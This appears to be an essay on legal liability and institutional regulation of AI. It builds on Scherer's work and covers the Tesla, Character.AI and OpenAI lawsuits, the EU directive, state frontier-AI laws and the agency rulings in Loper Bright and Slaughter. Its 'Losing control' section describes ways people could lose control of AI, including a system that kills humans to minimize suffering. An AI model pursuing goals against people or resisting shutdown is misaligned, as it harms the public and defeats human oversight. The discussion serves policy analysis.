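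Opacity caused more difficulty. One of the victims' experts, Mary Cummings, could not say whether the emergency brakes had failed on their own or Autopilot had suppressed them, because the systems were so closely connected. The victims avoided this problem by challenging Tesla's choices that could be judged without knowing why the brakes failed, such as letting Autopilot run on unsuitable roads.

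In August 2025 the jury put 67% of the responsibility on McGee and 33% on Tesla. Tesla owed more than $42 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages, meant as punishment, according to Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla*. Florida generally makes each defendant pay only its own share of compensation, so the $42 million covered about a third of the victims' losses. McGee had settled with the victims separately (Fortune, 2025). If he had been as untraceable as the software supplier in the robot example, they could have gone uncompensated for the other two-thirds.

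Claims Journal (2026) reported that Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, finding that the evidence "more than supported" it. Tesla's appeal was still pending that summer, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) and its allies urged the appeals court to overturn the verdict. They objected to the size of the punitive award and to what they saw as a new duty to fit non-standard safety features.

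Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, killed himself after using Character.AI, an app in which people talk to invented characters. She sued the app's maker and Google in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let nearly all of Garcia's claims go ahead. Conway wrote that by releasing the app, the companies had "created a foreseeable risk of harm" (quoted in Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*). That finding did not depend on anyone having foreseen a particular conversation.

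Conway treated the app as a product where Garcia's claims concerned defects in the app itself, but not where they concerned the ideas or expression in it. The title of Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* is broader than that ruling supports. A plaintiff who objects mainly to what a chatbot told someone will have to show that a design flaw caused it.

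The U.S. District Court (2025) also let Garcia sue Google as the maker of a component. She alleged that Google had contributed technology and computing and had helped build its models into the app. Conway contrasted this with an earlier case, in which designing seats with a carmaker did not make a company responsible for integrating them into the car. A volunteer who improves a software library is further removed than the seat maker. Under this approach, courts can hold the suppliers most involved in a product liable but not the remote ones, much as Scherer expected.

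The companies argued that the First Amendment protects a chatbot's output as speech, a defence that is not among Scherer's eight problems. Conway declined to accept this so early in the case. At that stage a judge assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true, so her ruling is weaker evidence than a verdict. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so the allegations were not tested at trial. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, the law professor Eric Goldman warned that early wins like this one might offer plaintiffs "false hope".

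In *Raine v. OpenAI*, the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine blame ChatGPT for his suicide. Their *Complaint* (2025) claims both strict liability and negligence, so they can still argue negligence if a court decides that ChatGPT is not a product. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. It says the chatbot told Adam to seek help more than 100 times and that he had shown signs of risk for years before using it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). It also argues that he broke its terms of use. The family's lawyer replied that Adam had used ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act", Metz reported.

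This resembles a superseding-cause defence, except that OpenAI points to the user's history and conduct rather than to anything the machine learned. By the summer of 2026 no court had ruled on the defence's merits, but the Superior Court of California (2026) had grouped the case with similar ones. Swift (2026), in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, reported that there were about two dozen such suits, that the total was expected to reach 50 or more, and that the litigation might last for years.

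Foreseeability has not blocked any of these three claims so far. The companies have fought mainly over causation, the user's own behaviour and whether software is a product. But the kinds of harm were fairly predictable, and the defendants were large companies that were easy to find. People who can't trace a maker seldom bring suits like these, so we can't infer much from these cases about how common that problem is.

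How broadly a harm is described has also begun to matter. In a federal case about a man who killed his mother and then himself, a judge considered whether OpenAI should have given a warning. According to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026), the answer depends on the specific risks OpenAI knew about, which may differ for self-harm and for violence against others.

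### Europe's answer to software that learns

The most distinctive part of Scherer's argument concerned what a system learns after sale, and none of the three cases depended on that. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, addresses such learning directly. It covers only products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, so no court has yet applied it.

Under the directive, software is a product, and its maker is strictly liable if a defect causes injury. When deciding whether a product is defective, a court must consider the effect of any ability to keep learning after sale. The preamble adds that a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes. This comes close to directly rejecting the idea that a system's experience could be a superseding cause.

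The directive also helps with the other difficulties. If several companies are liable for the same damage, the victim can collect full compensation from any one of them, so the pedestrian in the robot example would get the full $1 million. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court can presume a defect or its link to the injury, provided the victim shows that it is likely. Volunteers who develop free software outside any commercial activity are exempt, but a company that builds their software into a product is not.

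One defence still depends on a form of foreseeability. A manufacturer can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect given the state of scientific and technical knowledge at the time. This test is stricter than asking whether the manufacturer foresaw the problem, and member states may limit the defence. The defence could still matter for AI, because even developers often can't explain why a model behaves as it does. A court would have to decide whether a flaw was undiscoverable or would have been found with more testing.

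### Losing control

Better liability rules do much less for Scherer's other worry, that people might be unable to stop a system once it starts to do harm. He listed four ways to lose control:

- a malfunction, such as a corrupted file or a damaged sensor
- a security breach
- a computer's greater speed, which leaves people no time to intervene
- flawed programming

Scherer was most interested in the last of these, because designers could lose control as a direct but unintended result of their own choices. Russell and Norvig's textbook gives the example of a system designed to minimize human suffering. Humans will always find some way to suffer, so the system's best option is to kill them all. Without any ill will, such a system might correctly represent what its designers meant and still pursue the goal they gave it.

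Scherer distinguished a loss of local control, when the people legally responsible for a system can no longer control it, from a loss of general control, when no human can. If a thief hacks a delivery robot, the loss is only local, because the thief now controls the robot instead of its operator. The victim of a local loss can usually sue someone, even if the parties argue over who should have prevented it. A loss of general control could be much worse, though Scherer noted that it might not be very dangerous if the system's objectives matched the public's.

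The "flash crash" of 6 May 2010 showed how little time people may have to intervene. American share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour, as automated trading programs reacted to one another faster than people could follow. Human conduct may also have played a part, since American prosecutors later charged a London trader with contributing to the crash by placing orders he meant to cancel. Scherer's main point was that stock trades can at least theoretically be reversed afterwards, unlike much of what AI systems will do in other industries.

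Compensation requires that the victims, the defendant and the courts still exist after the harm, and in the worst catastrophes they may not. Liability can also fail to deter the harm in the first place, because a company can't pay more than it has. Suppose a company worth $10 billion is about to release a system with a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing $10 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $10 billion, so society should be willing to spend up to that much to remove the risk. But the company can lose only what it is worth, so its expected loss is at most $10 million. Even a perfectly enforced liability rule would give it only a thousandth of the incentive it should have to prevent the harm.

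Scherer concluded that if systems beyond human control were more than a theoretical possibility, governments would have to act before harm occurred. He added that the control problem doesn't make it harder to impose rules in advance. A rule about what developers may build or release takes effect while they can still change or abandon the system, so it doesn't depend on anyone being able to stop the system later.

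A regulator can act before harm occurs, but it still has to know what to require. Scherer thought it might be quite difficult to align a system's objectives with the public's, because human values are nearly impossible to define precisely. A rule could avoid that problem by forbidding the release of any system that people cannot reliably shut down, but the regulator would need a test that identifies such systems before their release.

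## Who is best placed to regulate AI: legislatures, agencies or courts?

Somebody has to write that test and decide what else developers must do. Legal scholars treat this as a question of institutional competence, meaning which kind of public body is best suited to make a given decision. Scherer found no earlier scholarship on the question as it applies to AI. He compared national legislatures, government agencies and the courts that hear injury claims, and assigned each a different role in regulation.

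Scherer left lobbying, tight budgets and corruption out of the comparison because they affect legislatures, agencies and courts alike. Money can buy lobbying in a legislature or an agency, and better lawyers and expert witnesses in court. Scholars had argued at length about which body suffers most, and Scherer did not try to settle the question. Leaving these problems out is reasonable when choosing among the three, but it makes all of them look better than they are. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, reported that technology industry lobbying had weakened SB 53, which lost safety and liability provisions before it passed.

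| | Main strengths | Main weaknesses | Job Scherer gave it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legislature | Answers to voters; can delegate | Little technical knowledge | Set the goals |
| Agency | Specialist staff; can act before harm | Slow rulemaking; distant from voters | Decide what the rules require |
| Court | Finds out what happened in one case | Acts late, one case at a time | Assign responsibility for harm |

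### How the three compare

Scherer wanted elected legislators to make the value judgements, such as how much risk the public should bear and whether police and military machines should ever act without a human decision. But he doubted that legislators knew much about technology or had time to learn. After the 2012 elections, the Democrats' campaign committee for the House of Representatives advised new members to spend four to five hours a day on fundraising and "strategic outreach" calls, about twice as long as party leaders expected them to spend on hearings and votes. A legislature can, however, leave the details to another body and take the power back if it dislikes the results.

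A legislature can design an agency for a particular problem, staff it with specialists, and let it write rules, investigate and enforce. But Scherer warned that the founding statute usually fixes an agency's leadership and procedures, so the agency loses much of its flexibility once the statute passes. He also warned that expertise is scarce when a technology is new, because the only people who understand the risks may be the researchers developing it. Companies can outbid the government for those researchers. AI research also changes direction, so experts on today's systems may struggle to assess the next ones.

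Agencies can act before harm occurs, but they may be slow. An American federal agency must prepare a regulatory analysis, get approval from a White House office and invite public comments before it issues a rule. By then the product may have injured people or become obsolete. Congress can shield agencies from politics, for example by stopping the president from firing their leaders at will, but voters then have less control over the agencies. In 1937 a presidential committee criticized the independent agencies as "a headless 'fourth branch' of the Government".

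Courts are best at establishing what happened in one case. Each side can make the other hand over documents about a product's design, and judges have long experience of dividing blame among several companies. But the focus on single cases makes courts worse at judging a technology as a whole. A jury in a crash case hears a lot about the person the car hit but very little about the crashes it avoided. Scherer agreed with Peter Huber that judges and juries tended to overrate unfamiliar dangers.

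Case law also develops slowly, which can be useful in a settled industry because later courts can abandon a bad rule, but is a drawback when the technology changes faster than courts can decide cases. Lawyers choose cases that are likely to pay, and Scherer suspected this would draw them to self-driving cars even if other AI was more dangerous.

### Certification in exchange for limited liability

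Scherer's proposed statute, the Artificial Intelligence Development Act, would give each body the work he thought it did best. Congress would set the goals, and a new agency would test AI systems and certify the ones it found safe. Certification would be voluntary. If a certified system injured someone, the victim would have to prove negligence. The makers and sellers of an uncertified system would face strict liability, and the victim could collect full damages from any one of them. Courts would decide these claims, including whether the system was still the version the agency had certified. Scherer preferred this to letting the agency ban AI systems because he feared bans would stifle innovation. He conceded that AI might need approval as strict as that for new drugs if it posed a catastrophic risk.

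In a second IEET commentary, Danaher thought the proposal neglected problems that Scherer had identified. If nobody can foresee what a system will do, an agency may be unable to certify it as safe. Scherer's agency could partly avoid this difficulty by certifying something narrower, such as a system's safety in one setting or people's ability to shut it down.

When the agency certifies an unsafe system, however, the victim may bear the loss. If the system injures someone in a way that no careful developer could have foreseen, nobody was negligent and the victim receives nothing. Scherer's compensation fund would not help, because it pays only people who have won a lawsuit against companies that are insolvent. If the same system had been uncertified, the victim could have recovered the full loss.

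Danaher also doubted that the proposal would reach scattered developers, since it assumes they want to sell a consumer product. The threat of strict liability does little to deter someone who modifies a downloaded model for private use and has no assets to lose. He still thought the system would probably be better than nothing.

California considered a similar exchange in 2025. Under the first draft of a bill called SB 813, private organisations approved by the state's attorney general would have certified AI systems. Certification would have been a defence to any claim for injury or property damage, except one for intentional misconduct. This was more generous to developers than Scherer's plan, which would have let people harmed by certified AI sue for negligence. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), an analysis for legislators, objected that immunity makes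 companies less careful and leaves injured people with losses they did not cause. The state's Chamber of Commerce and association of plaintiffs' lawyers both opposed the bill.

In September 2026, the governor signed a much weaker version that kept the voluntary certifiers but removed most of the incentive for developers to use them. Audits are voluntary, and an audit is only "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a later lawsuit, according to the statute's text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), so a developer can't know in advance how much legal protection an audit will provide.

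### State laws with national reach

Scherer left state legislatures out of his comparison. He thought a single state could regulate only a small fraction of AI research, which could easily move elsewhere, so its laws would probably have little effect. A treaty would reach further, but he thought one was unlikely unless countries already had their own rules or strongly agreed that AI posed a global catastrophic risk. Governments still have no comprehensive AI treaty. Three states have passed general laws on frontier AI, though Congress has not.

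New York followed California's SB 53 with its RAISE Act, and the governor of Illinois signed a third law on 6 July 2026. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) describes the three laws as very similar. All three require large developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents. Illinois also requires an annual audit by an independent third party, starting in 2028.

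Scherer looked at where research takes place, but a state also has power over companies that want to do business there. A developer can move its researchers out of Illinois much more easily than it can give up its customers there. Dougherty (2026) reported that lawmakers estimate the three states make up roughly 40% of the American AI market. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) concluded that the three laws effectively created a national standard.

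The standard does not yet require much. According to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026), the Illinois audits check whether companies comply with their own standards, so a company that promises less has less to prove. Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, found that California law set no substantive standard that a frontier model must meet before release. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends starting with transparency, arguing that the technology changes too fast for detailed rules.

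*Trust but Verify* (Singer and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar reason for California's approach. Companies have much of the technical expertise, so SB 53 lets them design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while public bodies check their claims. Scherer had worried that expertise would stay in the private sector, and California designed its law around that problem. More than a year after SB 53 passed, the state still faces basic choices about which companies to cover, how detailed their safety plans must be and how to sort incident reports.

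California may soon require more. In November 2026 a state agency, advised by four outside experts, recommended that the state set baseline standards itself and make independent testing mandatory. It also wanted the power to order an emergency shutdown and to cap "recursive self-improvement", in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. These proposals, announced in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), are not yet law. Under the state's usual timetable, a bill passed in 2027 would take effect in January 2028.

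The federal government could undo some of this. Moses notes that a Justice Department task force is targeting California's AI laws. According to Lawfare, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has asserted that federal law implicitly overrides state AI laws. If the courts agree, state laws could have as little effect as Scherer expected, though for a different reason.

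### Can an American agency still be independent?

Two Supreme Court rulings have weakened the kind of agency Scherer had in mind. In June 2024 the Court held that judges may not defer to an agency's reading of a law simply because the law is ambiguous, according to SCOTUSblog's *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. An agency that tries to stretch an old statute to cover AI will therefore find it harder to win in court.

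*Loper Bright* would constrain a new agency less if the agency had a clear mandate. The Congressional Research Service's *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo and the Future of Agency Interpretations* explains that courts still review an agency's policy choice leniently when a statute leaves that choice to the agency. Scherer's agency would have express authority to make rules. If Congress ratified the agency's definition of AI by statute, as he wanted, the definition would not depend on judicial deference either.

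The second ruling does more damage to Scherer's plan, which called for an independent Board of Governors to write the rules for AI. His example of how to protect such a board was the Federal Reserve, the American central bank. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the president can fire FTC commissioners at will, although a statute allowed removal only for reasons such as neglect of duty. The ruling overturned a 1935 precedent that Congress had relied on to create independent agencies.

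On the same day, the Court upheld the protection for the Federal Reserve's governors, citing the bank's "distinct historical tradition". An AI agency has no such tradition. The Court also treats issuing binding rules for private parties as executive power, and Scherer's board would decide who escapes strict liability. This weakens the argument that voluntary certification is too mild to count as executive power. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concluded that Congress probably can no longer protect the members of commissions that exercise such powers.

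An agency can function without this protection. Tech Policy Press' *The Supreme Court’s Decision in Trump v. Slaughter Is Misguided* points out that presidents could already fire the head of the Environmental Protection Agency at will, and the agency still does its job. *Slaughter* leaves an agency's specialist staff and its power to act early in place, but it removes a defence against political pressure in individual decisions. That defence matters in an industry with only a few leading companies.

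Wilf-Townsend (2026), in *How Trump v. Slaughter Strengthens the Case for Third-Party AI Regulation*, describes how the Commerce Secretary ordered Anthropic in June 2026 to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two models it had launched three days earlier. In practice, this meant cutting off everyone. The government had published no standards for the decision. Wilf-Townsend accepts that it had reason to worry about cyberattacks, but argues that such orders make favouritism hard to rule out. He suggests giving routine testing to private auditors whom officials cannot dismiss at short notice, with a federal agency overseeing them.

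Private auditors have their own conflicts of interest. Wilf-Townsend cites an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where auditors chosen and paid by factories systematically under-reported pollution. The auditors reported more accurately when researchers assigned them at random, paid them from a common pool and monitored them better. SB 813 bars payments that depend on an audit's result, but it still lets the company under review pay the auditor.

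In *SCOTUS killed the independent agency. AI governance doesn't need one*, Freedman proposes that independent testers measure what AI systems can do and elected politicians decide how to respond. He has an interest in this because his organisation, Fathom, sponsored SB 813 and hoped to become a certifier. This division of labour is sensible, but it does not oblige an administration to act on results it dislikes. Congress could also require a supermajority vote before a commission acts, but that would be a weak safeguard if the president could fire the members who disagreed. However, leaving their seats empty might stop the commission from acting at all.

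### A late rule and a hard test in court

The EU's AI Act shows how slowly detailed rules can take effect. Its duties for high-risk uses such as hiring were due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amendment that came into force six days earlier postponed them to 2 December 2027, and postponed those for AI in regulated products to August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The first of these duties will now apply more than six and a half years after the European Commission proposed the Act.

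The delay supports Scherer's warning about rulemaking. Legislators had agreed on the goals by 2024, but the technical standards detailing how companies could comply were not ready. Companies had also lobbied for more time, so the missing standards may not fully explain the delay. California's SB 53 took effect about three months after the governor signed it, largely because it left companies to write their own safety standards.

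A bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress in October 2026 would give courts a role that fits poorly with Scherer's view of them. The government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Scherer trusted courts to establish what had already happened, but the bill would require a judge to predict what a new technology might do, after hearing from experts chosen by each side. The government might also have to wait until the danger was close, when stopping it could be much harder.

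The argument for using a court is stronger after *Slaughter*. The president cannot fire a federal judge, and a company facing an order like the one in June could make the government produce its evidence. If judges overrate new dangers, as Scherer thought, they might be too willing to block a model. The main problem is that the government would have to prove its case before acting. A law could instead let an agency block a model for a few days and require the agency to justify any longer ban in court. That would allow a quick response without leaving the final decision to a political appointee.

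### Does AI need its own regulator?

Some critics oppose giving any public body broad power over AI in advance. Thierer, O'Sullivan and Russell (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Public Policy*, a paper for the free-market Mercatus Center, argued for "permissionless innovation", under which developers should be free to proceed unless someone makes a compelling case that an invention will cause serious harm, and the law can deal with other problems as they arise. This approach leaves much of the regulation of AI to courts and existing laws.

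*Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (Arbel, Tokson and Lin, 2024) argued that governments should regulate AI as a technology as well as its individual uses. A medical regulator can assess a program that reads scans, but it has no obvious responsibility for a general-purpose model that might escape its developer's control or help someone build a weapon.

The disagreement depends largely on whether society can correct its mistakes afterwards. Scherer thought lawsuits might be enough if AI kept advancing gradually, but he did not expect courts to anticipate much faster progress. The Mercatus approach works well for a faulty shopping assistant, because the harm is limited and a court can order compensation. It is much riskier for a model that could cause a catastrophe, because proof of serious harm may come too late. Existing regulators could therefore keep regulating AI in medicine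 or transport, while a specialised agency dealt with the most capable general-purpose models.
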